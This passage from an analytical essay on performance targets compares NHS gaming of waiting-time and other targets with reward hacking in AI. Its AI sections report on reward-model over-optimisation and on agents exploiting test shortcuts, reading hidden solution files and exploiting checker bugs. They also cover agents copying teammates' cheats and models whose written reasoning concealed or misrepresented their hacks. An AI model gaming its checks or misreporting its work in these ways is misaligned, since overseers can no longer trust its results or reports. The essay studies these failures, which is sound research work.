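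The blind process reaches the same allocation as the planner, so tunnel vision requires only optimisation. The planner gets there sooner, but a human planner may also stop early. A manager who cares somewhat about patients would see the unmeasured work suffering and might settle on eight hours of measured work and two of unmeasured work. The coin-tossing clinic has nothing to stop it early, because its rule does not depend on *u*.

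### Unmeasured work in hospitals

According to Goddard and colleagues, Smith's 1993 study of maternity units identified seven ways in which publishing perinatal mortality rates might do harm, and found compelling evidence that some had occurred. Managers were concentrating on perinatal deaths at the expense of other aspects of performance. Maternity units were paying less attention than before to their effects on the rest of the health service and to long-term outcomes. All three failures therefore appeared with a single indicator, which measured something everybody agreed was important.

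Goddard and colleagues' own study, published in 1998, was broader. Senior staff at each of two NHS regional offices nominated four district general hospitals that they thought showed a wide range of performance. The researchers planned to interview the chief executive, the medical director, a nurse manager and a junior doctor at each of the eight trusts. One junior doctor did not attend, which left 31 interviews. The researchers held another ten with the regional offices and the health authorities that bought the trusts' services, for a total of 41.

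Staff at every level thought the indicators gave too narrow a picture, and they complained most often about waiting times. A medical director said that staff felt pressure to "manage the waiting lists rather than the patients". Some trusts had treated every cataract patient on the list because this shortened it cheaply, while people who needed more expensive operations went on waiting. Others gave priority to patients who had waited longest, regardless of their medical condition. At one health authority, a senior person spent most of the working week chasing a trust about individual patients close to the waiting-time limit.

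More indicators would not necessarily have helped. A finance director thought there were already too many for anyone to do well on all of them, and expected people to waste time trying to find out which one really counted. In the multitask model, this would mean working out which results earned a commission.

These are people's accounts of their own and their neighbours' behaviour, from hospitals that officials had picked, and the study did not measure how much care the neglected patients lost. The harm is clearer at Bristol Eye Hospital, where managers met a target for new patients' first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003), which describes a parliamentary committee's report, 25 people went blind or lost some of their sight. Bevan and Hood add that the figure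 came from the hospital's clinical incident forms over two years and is probably too low.

The committee had relied on evidence from an eye surgeon in Bristol. Its chairman, Tony Wright, told Parliament the next year that newspapers had inflated the number of patients from tens to hundreds and then thousands (Hansard, 2004). In the same speech he defended targets in general, because people who ran health, police and education services had told the committee that targets gave their work a focus. That focus leads to tunnel vision when a scheme directs it at only part of the work.

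The managers in Bristol knew about the target, so the case cannot show that awareness was unnecessary. But a clinic that tried several booking rules and kept whichever one shortened waits for first appointments could easily have ended up with the same rule, and follow-up patients would still have lost their appointments.

A controller may not notice such losses. England later gave its hospitals star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one grade, according to Bevan and Hood. They cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. A top-rated hospital could contain a scandalously poor service.

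### Other people's results

The arithmetic of the ten hours is the same if *u* is time spent helping another department. The clinic's indicator still rises as that help disappears, and the loss appears in someone else's figures, if it is recorded at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply their model to people who divide their time between individual projects and teamwork. If the employer cannot identify each person's contribution to the team, rewarding individual projects is dangerous because people will shift their effort from teamwork to those projects.

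Rewarding the team instead may lead some members to rely on the efforts of others, as Smith pointed out in 1995. In a team of ten that shares a bonus equally, a member whose work adds £100 to the bonus receives £10 of it. Smith concluded that a controller may have to accept some suboptimisation to get the benefits of an incentive.

The 1998 interviews found conflicts of this kind within trusts and between organisations. A trust's overall objectives did not always match the incentives of its staff, and financial aims were especially hard to reconcile with doctors' clinical priorities. The most common example between organisations was "bed blocking", in which a patient stays in hospital because health and social services cannot agree who is responsible for the next stage of care.

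Many of the junior doctors knew little about the indicators, and one said that performance indicators had no impact on the job. The junior doctors mainly wanted a good reference for their next post, which did not always fit the trust's aims. This is suboptimisation without awareness of the official scheme, but the doctors were certainly aware of the consultants who would write their references, which makes it weaker evidence that failures can arise without a strategic actor. The earlier example, in which the ministry expanded hospitals that happened to discharge patients early, is clearer evidence because nobody in those hospitals was trying to please anyone.

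### Results that arrive too late

Suppose a task costs 1 now and returns 2 in four years' time. It is clearly worth doing if a gain counts the same whenever it arrives. If each year's delay multiplies the value of a gain by a weight *γ*, the task is worth

−1 + 2*γ*⁴

The return is worth 0.82 today if *γ* = 0.8, which is less than the cost, and 1.31 if *γ* = 0.9, which is more. The task is therefore worth doing only if *γ* is above about 0.84.

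A manager can act on a low weight without being impatient by nature. The 1998 study quotes the new chief executive of a failing trust on the person who had the job before: "The last guy got out of here before it hit the fan." Several chief executives had inherited serious financial or clinical problems, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that their predecessors might have acted differently had they expected to stay. If a manager has an even chance of leaving before the four years are up, and cares only about results while in post, the expected return falls from 2 to 1 and the task no longer gains the manager anything. (Longer tenure would weaken this effect, though it has other consequences.)

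Overall, the interviews provided less evidence of myopia than of tunnel vision. Respondents agreed that most indicators were short-term, and one chief executive complained of being treated like a leper for failing to balance the books in a single year. But most respondents were fairly optimistic. The regional offices knew that some trusts had poor finances and tolerated this because a longer-term plan was in place. They used informal knowledge as well as the indicators, which reduced the effect of a one-year score.

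Selection can produce myopia without anyone weighing the future. In a simple example, managers act from habit: "investors" take on the task every year and "spenders" never do. An investor's results are worse than a spender's by 1 in each of the first four years, then better by 1 each year as the returns arrive. If the ministry adds up each manager's results since appointment, the investor doesn't draw level until the eighth year. A ministry that replaces its weakest managers after three or four years will therefore fill the service with spenders, even if it sincerely wants investment and no manager knows when it reviews results.

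Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar argument about the upkeep of equipment. A worker who earns a piece rate for output may wear out the employer's machine, because accounts record its loss of value poorly. The damage appears in the figures only later, when the machine fails.

In AI training the weight *γ* often appears explicitly, as the discount factor. Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by rewarding what it does over a series of steps, and the quantity that training raises is

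*G* = *R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

where *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.001 of its value at the lower figure and 0.90 at the higher one.

The length of a training episode can have a harsher effect. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a conversation or a coding task, after which the grader's score is final. If the episode stops after three years in the example above, the return in the fourth year counts for nothing, even with *γ* = 1. Similarly, a model that writes code may earn full marks for a program that passes today's tests but will be hard to maintain next year. That difficulty arises after the episode, so it does not affect training. This does not require the model to prefer the present, because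 training reinforces whatever raised the score before the episode ended.

### Poor research methods without dishonest researchers

Science offers a fuller test of whether selection alone is enough. Universities often judge researchers by how much they publish, which may lead some to cut corners on purpose. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argued in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that methods would deteriorate even if nobody cut corners on purpose.

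They simulated 100 laboratories. Each has its own level of effort, which represents how carefully it conducts its studies. More effort produces fewer false positives (findings of an effect that does not exist) but makes each study take longer. Laboratories gain credit by publishing, and for new hypotheses only positive findings count. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The simulation chooses the new laboratory's parent by drawing a random group of laboratories and picking the one with the most credit. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change, much as students carry on their teachers' methods.

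The equations show why carelessness pays. If *W* is the chance that a laboratory detects an effect that is really there, and *e* is its effort, its false-positive rate is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

With *W* at 0.8, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent at an effort of 75, which is the conventional standard in many sciences, and 67 per cent at the minimum effort of 1. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory, with an effort of 75, gets a positive result from 12.5 per cent of its studies, and 36 per cent of those results are false. A careless laboratory, with an effort of 1, gets a positive result from 68 per cent of its studies, and 88 per cent of those are false. The careless laboratory also completes more studies in the same time, so it publishes roughly nine times as much.

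When Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, it fell towards the minimum and a growing share of published findings were false. They then let laboratories repeat one another's studies and heavily penalised any laboratory whose finding failed to replicate, which slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

The simulated laboratories cannot intend anything, because each is a few numbers, none of which represents the publication count or the people who use it. The simulation therefore tests whether tunnel vision occurs without a strategic actor, and it does. The neglected result is whether the findings are true, which the publication count does not measure.

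A simulation can show that selection is sufficient to produce an effect, but not that selection produced it in actual science. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed six decades of surveys of statistical power, the quantity *W*, in the social and behavioural sciences, and found that it had stayed low throughout despite repeated calls for larger studies. This would be expected if universities reward quantity, but researchers who knowingly chose small, quick studies would produce the same record.

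### Learned reward models

Chatbot developers face the teachers' problem on a large scale, because people cannot score every answer a model gives in training. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy's score after the quality of the answers has begun to fall.

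The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. To measure true quality cheaply, they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller proxies on its verdicts. One of their methods, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They found that true quality followed a curve close to

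*d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. Quality rises at first, peaks when *d* = *a*/2*b* and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues note that the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

In best-of-*n*, a model writes *n* answers and a separate grader keeps the one it scores highest. The model itself is unchanged, so even if it represents something about graders in general, it cannot be responding to this one. The quality of the chosen answers still falls if *n* is large enough.

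*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) shows that over-optimisation still occurs. The judge is an expert model that gives both scores and written comments. A proxy that learned only from the scores went wrong within 200 steps of training in every round, even though the researchers updated it with fresh judgements between rounds. A proxy that also learned from the comments held up better. In the multitask model's terms, the comments probably meant that more of the work was measured.

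*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that searched for answers to questions and received partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. During training the reward held at 0.50, while the share of answers that were exactly right fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. If both figures describe the same questions and an exact answer earns 1, the average credit for the remaining answers must have risen from about 0.32 to 0.38, offsetting the loss of exact answers. The reward did not rise in this case, but anyone tracking it alone would have missed the loss of about a quarter of the exactly right answers.

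### When a proxy does harm

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimising a proxy backfires in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for the best route. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it does not estimate the rate for chatbots. But the fall did not require a strategic actor, because the agents were little more than tables of actions and had no representation of a grader.

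Their explanation is geometric. If a proxy is a reasonable guide, moving in the direction that improves it also improves the true reward at first. Eventually the process reaches a limit on what is possible and can improve the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may reduce the true reward. The ten-hour day is such a limit. While a clinic has idle time, it can do more measured work without harming patients. The harm begins when additional measured work takes time from unmeasured work.

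Another approach looks at the errors in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an error unrelated to it. They ask what happens to *G* among the options with the highest *M*. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and the measure loses its value as a guide only very slowly. If very large errors are more common than very large values of *G*, the options with the top scores are mostly those with the largest errors, and choosing more strictly can make the true result worse.

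In such cases a measure needs to be very accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign, meaning that the measure gradually stops distinguishing among the best options but the goal keeps improving. They also construct a case in which extreme errors are common and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. The strictest selection then drives the goal to its minimum. None of these results requires an assumption about what the measured party knows or wants.

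Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a developer cannot locate the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the developer's intention, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a limit on how hard they optimise. Karwowski and colleagues offer a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but it requires a bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. The two positions are compatible, since such a bound is the sort of description that Maier and colleagues say is missing. Maier and colleagues also claim that severe failure is plausibly the default. That claim is less secure, because the formal results show that it depends on the errors, and nobody has measured those for a general-purpose model.

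Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model itself to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that answer quality has more aspects than any evaluation can cover, that training responds to the evaluation, and that the model has limited resources. They prove that the model will put too few of those resources into the aspects that nobody evaluates. Their central quantity is *λ*, the degree to which the score, rather than the developer's real aims, drives behaviour. An aspect that the evaluation covers gets the weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*, where *r* is its weight in the score and *w* is its true importance, while an aspect that the evaluation omits gets only (1 − *λ*)*w*.

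In the ten-hour example, with *r* and *w* equal to 1, a *λ* of zero gives the even split. A *λ* of 0.5 gives eight hours of measured work and two of unmeasured, and the true value falls from 4.47 to 4.24. As *λ* approaches 1, the unmeasured hours approach zero.

Wang and Huang require only that the model behave as if it were maximising such a formula, not that it pursue any of this. The clinic that tossed coins would also meet this condition once its rota had settled. They propose to estimate *λ* by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, but this detects only models that can tell when someone is evaluating them, so it would miss the simplest cases. If blind training has given a model a fixed habit of neglecting unmeasured work, the model will neglect it in both conditions, and the estimate of *λ* will be zero however bad the neglect is.

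## Measure fixation, or meeting the target without serving its purpose

Measure fixation can arise from optimisation alone or from awareness of the measurer. Staff who meet the letter of a standard without serving its purpose may be following a habit that survived because it scored well, or using a trick that someone noticed, and it is often hard to tell which.

### What the staff had to know

The "hello nurse" who greeted emergency patients within five minutes could do the job without having heard of the five-minute standard. Whoever created the post probably had heard of it, since the greeting cost money and, as Goddard and Smith note, may have done little for patients' satisfaction or health. But suppose that in some departments a nurse already happened to greet everyone at the door. If the ministry expanded the departments with the best figures, greeting would spread even though nobody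 had designed it to meet a standard.

It is even easier to imagine that the GP surgeries that refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead were unaware of the government's 48-hour target. A surgery might take only same-day bookings because this reduces missed appointments. It would then meet the target perfectly without knowing about it, but its patients would still be unable to arrange a visit for the following week. The government may not have foreseen this. Bevan and Hood report that Tony Blair, then prime minister, was apparently nonplussed when a voter asked about it during the 2005 election campaign.

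Another target required hospitals to move patients admitted as emergencies into a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them "beds". The patient stayed on the same trolley, so the main change was its name. This is harder to explain by selection alone. Selection could favour a hospital that had always called its hallway trolleys beds for some unrelated reason, but that would be a coincidence. It is much more likely that somebody knew how the target defined a bed.

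All three acts could occur without awareness of the measurer, but some are more likely to than others. A blind process will usually take longer to produce an act by chance if the act depends more on the exact wording of a rule.

Staff can also defeat a target's purpose by sincerely trying to meet it, without looking for a loophole. Goddard and Smith describe a target of a two-week maximum wait for outpatients with suspected cancer. It may favour people who might have cancer over those who do have it, and so lengthen cancer patients' average wait.

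### Why results crowd just inside a limit

Many targets are pass or fail. Under a four-hour emergency department target, a wait of 239 minutes passes and one of 241 minutes fails. Bevan and Hood describe "threshold effects", in which providers that miss the target have a reason to improve and those well inside it have a reason to let their performance slip, so results crowd around the limit. A provider with mostly excellent results and a few failures may score worse than a mediocre one whose results all fall just inside the limit.

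A manager can produce this crowding on purpose. Suppose one doctor is free, each patient needs ten minutes, and two patients are waiting, one for 225 minutes and the other for 300. If the doctor sees the 300-minute patient first, that patient leaves after 310 minutes and the other after 245, so both miss the target. If the doctor sees the 225-minute patient first, that patient leaves after 235 minutes and meets the target, while the other leaves after 320 and misses it. The waits add up to 555 minutes either way. A manager who understands the target will put patients who can still meet it ahead of those who have already missed it.

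Trial and error can lead to the same policy. Suppose a department tries a new way of ordering its queue each month and keeps it if a score rises, without knowing what the score measures. If it happens to prioritise patients who have waited 200 to 240 minutes, it will probably keep that rule, and departures will bunch just before four hours.

Coughlan, Eatock and Patel, in *Simulating the use of re-prioritisation as a wait-reduction strategy*, modelled a West London emergency department that used a similar rule. Their program reviews each patient's priority 150, 180, 210, 230 and 240 minutes after arrival, and moves those with the highest priority to the front of each queue. The simulated lengths of stay closely matched the real ones (correlation 0.98) and had the same peak at four hours. A fixed rule is therefore enough to produce the peak, without any understanding of the target. But the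 hospital had adopted the practice to meet the target, so the match does not show that the rule itself arose without that intention.

Providers can also crowd towards the pass mark from above, as good ones get worse, but only if their extra performance uses up something, such as money or staff time. If the pass mark is 75 per cent, a provider at 95 per cent gains nothing over one at 76 per cent, but it loses nothing either unless the higher score takes more resources. This is true whether a manager weighs the extra spending or a blind process selects for low spending as well as for passing.

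English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before star ratings, some managed only 40 per cent. By the end of 2002–03 the worst managed nearly 70 per cent, but Bevan and Hood thought services were trying to meet the target and not exceed it. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from the countryside to towns. Moving depots would let ambulances reach more calls within eight minutes, but people in rural areas would wait longer, and those longer waits would limit how far a service could exceed 75 per cent. A cluster of results near the target therefore does not prove that services deliberately avoided exceeding it.

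### The dispute over the four-hour target

Researchers have much more evidence on England's four-hour target for emergency departments, but they disagree about how much harm it did. From January 2005, hospitals had to admit or discharge at least 98 per cent of patients within four hours. The government lowered the threshold to 95 per cent in 2010 and, according to the Nuffield Trust, later set interim thresholds of 76 per cent for March 2024 and 78 per cent for March 2025.

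Reported waits fell quickly. Bevan and Hood quote the National Audit Office, which found that 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, but only 5.3 per cent did in April to June 2004. Waits fell even though more people were using the service, and the auditors found evidence that patients were more satisfied. However, the official share of patients who spent no more than four hours there in 2004–05 was 96 per cent, while the share in a patient survey was 77 per cent.

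Bevan and Hood list five tactics that hospitals used. One study found that waits peaked at the four-hour mark. Surveys by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while their performance counted. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed the response to other emergencies. The fifth tactic, the hallway trolleys, concerned the 12-hour target.

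These tactics required different amounts of knowledge. Bringing in extra staff only for the measured period is good evidence of awareness, because the hospital has to know when that period is. A queue of ambulances could begin because the department was full, and then persist because it improved the figures. The inquiries, surveys and anecdotes that Bevan and Hood drew on show that the tactics existed, but not how much they contributed to the improvement.

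Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They looked for two kinds of harm: less effort on unmeasured work, and gaming, which they define as making measured performance appear better when it is not. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of any of the harms predicted from the waiting-time target.

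The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they define gaming differently. If staff hurry a patient out after three hours and 55 minutes, the wait really is shorter, so this is not gaming by Kelman and Friedman's definition, but Bevan and Hood count the resulting peak in departures as a gaming response. National data may also not show a tactic that only a few hospitals used, even if it did serious harm there.

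The peak in departures just before the limit is well established. According to VoxEU, more than 10 per cent of patients left in the last ten minutes in 2011–12 and 2012–13. But Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes some trusts in 2007–08 that dealt with most patients quickly and had no last-minute surge. The King's Fund links the pass-or-fail target to a rise in hospital admissions as the limit approaches, and suggests that staff with more time could have avoided some of these admissions.

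Part of the peak may exist only in the records. Coughlan and colleagues suggest that staff may have written 3:59 for a patient who left at 4:01, because their program released slightly more patients just after four hours than the hospital had recorded. The health data company CHKS (2016) counted more than 300 deaths in minute 239 and fewer than 25 in minute 241. Staff cannot time a death to suit a target, so the way they recorded the times probably explains much of that difference.

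Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated what waits would have been without the target and compared them with actual waits. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and distorted some medical decisions, but that mortality fell by 14 per cent. If they are right, hospitals responded to the limit itself, as Bevan and Hood argued, and patients still gained overall, as Kelman and Friedman argued. Staff who focus on the time limit can still serve the target's purpose if that purpose depends largely on time.

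### Optional shortcuts for AI agents

Hospital records seldom show what staff were thinking. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, leave a fuller record because they usually write about their work as they do it.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three kinds of data-analysis task. Each contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one, and the agents were free to ignore it. In one task, the agent has to predict a number *y* for each row of data, where

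*y* = *β*·*x* + *b* + noise

Here *x* is a list of 50 measurements, *β* is a fixed set of weights, and *b* is an amount specific to the row's source, such as a user or device. About 40 per cent of the variation in *y* comes from the measurements, 40 per cent from *b* and 20 per cent from noise.

The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can predict a source's value by averaging its four training values. This accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation on the public test, compared with at most 40 per cent for a method that uses only the measurements. The hidden test has new sources, so an agent can't use this method there.

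The instructions told agents to keep a change if the public score improved and undo it otherwise, the same rule the coin-tossing clinic followed. An agent could try a dozen standard methods, find that averaging by source scored best and submit it, without recognising this as a shortcut. Prasad and colleagues count such a case as reward hacking. Their instructions to the AI models that judged the runs cover both deliberate exploitation and "ordinary optimization" that settles on a faulty measure.

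On average, the two judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking, and they agreed on 681 of the 1,258 runs. Another AI model then read what the agents had written in those 681 runs.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33.0% |
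| Showed no awareness of a problem | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The agent either identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in 404 runs (59.3 per cent). These figures depend on imperfect AI judges. Each of the two judges that identified reward hacking agreed with human readers on 19 of 25 deliberately difficult cases.

### What a written remark proves

The 113 runs in which an agent questioned its method and submitted the result anyway are the best evidence of awareness. Blind trial and error could still have found the method, but the agent had represented the problem with it before submitting the result.

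The 291 runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success are more ambiguous. The agent may have seen a loophole and used it, or it may have treated the repeated sources as a legitimate feature of the data, as an analyst might when predicting what returning customers will buy. An agent can recognise a pattern in the data without representing who scores the work and acting on that. The remark may also come from a summary written at the end, which would describe the method but not show why the agent chose it.

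Agents' descriptions of their behaviour also change more easily than the behaviour itself. Prasad and colleagues repeated each task with an added warning against such shortcuts, which reduced the hacking rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. In 238 pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the warning, the share that recognised the shortcut but called it a success fell from 55.5 per cent without the warning to 36.6 per cent with it, while the share that explicitly recognised it as invalid rose from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent.

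A model's silence about a shortcut is even weaker evidence of what it represented. The agent that used the Kimi K2.5 model showed no awareness in 16 of its 34 hacking runs and left no text in four more. In those runs, it may have represented nothing about the shortcut, or represented it without writing it down. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models that often hacked while their written reasoning left the hack out or presented it as legitimate. When questioned, one of these models could still identify the techniques as reward hacking. A stronger test would change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

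### Reasoning training and harder tasks

Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems, often in mathematics and programming, after working through them in writing. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of models for specification gaming, which is roughly another name for reward hacking. Each pair was a model before and after reasoning training. In one of the eight settings, a data-entry job, one task file is empty and the model can score well by inventing an answer. In another, a customer-service model can withhold a feedback link from angry customers.

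The later model gamed more often in all four pairs, by a relative 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. The models had trained on coding problems, so the larger increase there would fit a habit that survived because it scored well. But a model that had learned to reason about its tasks might also find more loopholes. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to hack at all, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

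Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried to test whether models hack from habit or on purpose by varying how much they reasoned before acting. If hacks are "instinctual" and models tend to reason in good faith, more reasoning should make them reconsider and hack less, whereas purposeful hacking should increase. All six models hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error ranges overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. These results suggest that hacking can arise both from habit and on purpose, even within a single model.

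Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, used software instead of judges to detect hacking. They gave models simple games and a set of computer files, and hid the solution in one file and an exploitable bug in another. The software recorded a hack whenever a model read the solution or exploited the bug. They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, making Wordle harder, for example, by allowing fewer guesses. In most combinations of model and game, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

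We would expect harder tasks to lead to more use of loopholes with or without a strategist. A strategist would look for a loophole when honest attempts were failing. Under blind trial and error, honest attempts would score less often, so the shortcut would make up a larger share of what worked. The automatic check also cannot distinguish a model that searched for the solution from one that opened every file out of routine.

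In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The later uses look like habit, and the first may have required more understanding.

### How the habit spreads

A provider or an AI agent can use a loophole that another has found. Bevan and Hood thought the transparency of England's star ratings had strengthened their "Gresham's law", by which gaming drives out honesty. They also thought the share of providers who gamed had probably grown.

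*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests it could see expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. An agent could either write code aimed at passing the test, which the instructions forbade, or report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The cheaters copied the idea but wrote their own code. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted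 cheat.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw its six neighbours' programs without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

In principle, imitation needs no strategy. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation inherited careless methods from successful parents, and none of them represented anything. Hu and colleagues analyse when a hack will spread among programming agents that learn from one another's accepted work. Suppose that a small share *x* of the accepted programs are hacks and that each agent looks at *k* of them. It then has a chance of about *kx* of seeing a hack, and adopts it with probability *θ*. If *u* is the chance that an agent with only honest examples writes a program that passes, the share of hacks in the next round is roughly

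*x* × (*kθ*/*u*)

With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, the share falls by over a third each round on easy tasks (*u* = 0.8) and doubles on hard ones (*u* = 0.25). The calculation doesn't depend on why agents copy. Hu and colleagues found that actual adoption varied widely between models, because an agent must be both able and willing to use the hack.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying in his experiments. Agents may have learned a method from the record, since every correct program failed and a teammate's cheat was an example that worked. They may also have taken the record as permission, because the "accepted" label indicates what the system tolerates. An agent can reuse a working example without any awareness of the measurer, but to respond to permission it must at least represent what the check approves.

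The labels did affect copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid showed agents the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. In another experiment, agents working alone saw no example, only a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence. The agents working alone had nobody to imitate, so information about the scoring must have changed their behaviour. They may have been trying to satisfy the check, or may have read the sentence as a change to the rules.

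But permission cannot explain all the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A working method was probably enough to lead those agents to cheat.

Both kinds of behaviour may have occurred in an experiment in which 100 DeepMind agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a weakness in the proof checker and recorded it as a breakthrough for future use. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. Unlike the agent that found the weakness, an agent that borrowed one of these proofs as a model of good work did not need to understand anything about the checker.

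## Misrepresentation and whether false reports need intent

An AI agent submits a false result unintentionally when it borrows a fraudulent proof that it believes is sound. Public servants do the same when they unknowingly pass on a colleague's wrong figures. Smith divided misrepresentation into creative reporting and fraud. Goddard and colleagues' 1998 definition, the "deliberate manipulation of data", covers both forms but excludes unintended false reports.

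By that definition, misrepresentation always requires awareness of the measurer. However, a controller who relies on the figures will first want to know whether they are false in the measured party's favour. The controller can check this by comparing the report with what happened, but needs different evidence to tell whether anyone meant the report to be false.

A medical director interviewed by Goddard and colleagues had shocked his juniors by suggesting that they make up the trust's figures on patients' complaints. The NHS Executive, the service's central management body, wanted the complaints sorted differently from how the trust already sorted them for its local purchaser, and inventing the numbers would save five hours. The figures would have been deliberately false, but the trust would have gained only time. Others complained that the data behind many indicators contained so many errors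 that they had no confidence in the results, although nobody had set out to mislead.

### "Massaging" the figures

Some interviewees were confident that nobody in their organisation misreported anything. Others gave examples of misreporting, including their own. Most said they were "massaging" the data rather than misrepresenting it, and only presenting themselves in the "best possible light".

The recording rules often let hospitals mislead without lying outright. For example, hospitals were under pressure to show a low rate of D&C, an operation to scrape the lining of the womb, but the official returns included only the first procedure listed for each patient. Staff could list the D&C second, which kept every entry in the patient's record true but made the hospital's reported rate too low. When counting outpatients seen within 30 minutes, a hospital could also leave out clinics where the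 consultant had been ill.

Whoever first changed the order of the codes presumably knew how the count worked, but a clerk who later learned the order from a colleague might not have. A hospital could therefore keep under-reporting after everyone who understood the effect of the order had left.

In some cases the organisation that was supposed to hold a trust to account helped it misreport its performance. A finance director at a health authority said the authority had "definitely" colluded with the local trust to misrepresent the efficiency index, because authorities could get more money only by showing increases in care that had not happened. Each year's figures had to be consistent with the previous year's, so they moved further and further from reality.

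Trusts sometimes had a reason to make themselves look worse. Extra money tended to go to those that missed their waiting-time targets, and some chief executives said it was fairly easy to "extend" a waiting list to argue for a share. Whether a false figure benefits the measured party therefore depends on what the controller rewards.

### What auditors and inspectors found

In interviews, people can report only what they know about and are willing to admit. Bevan and Hood collected the findings of outside checks. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. However, spot checks are much better at detecting wrong numbers than at establishing why someone entered them.

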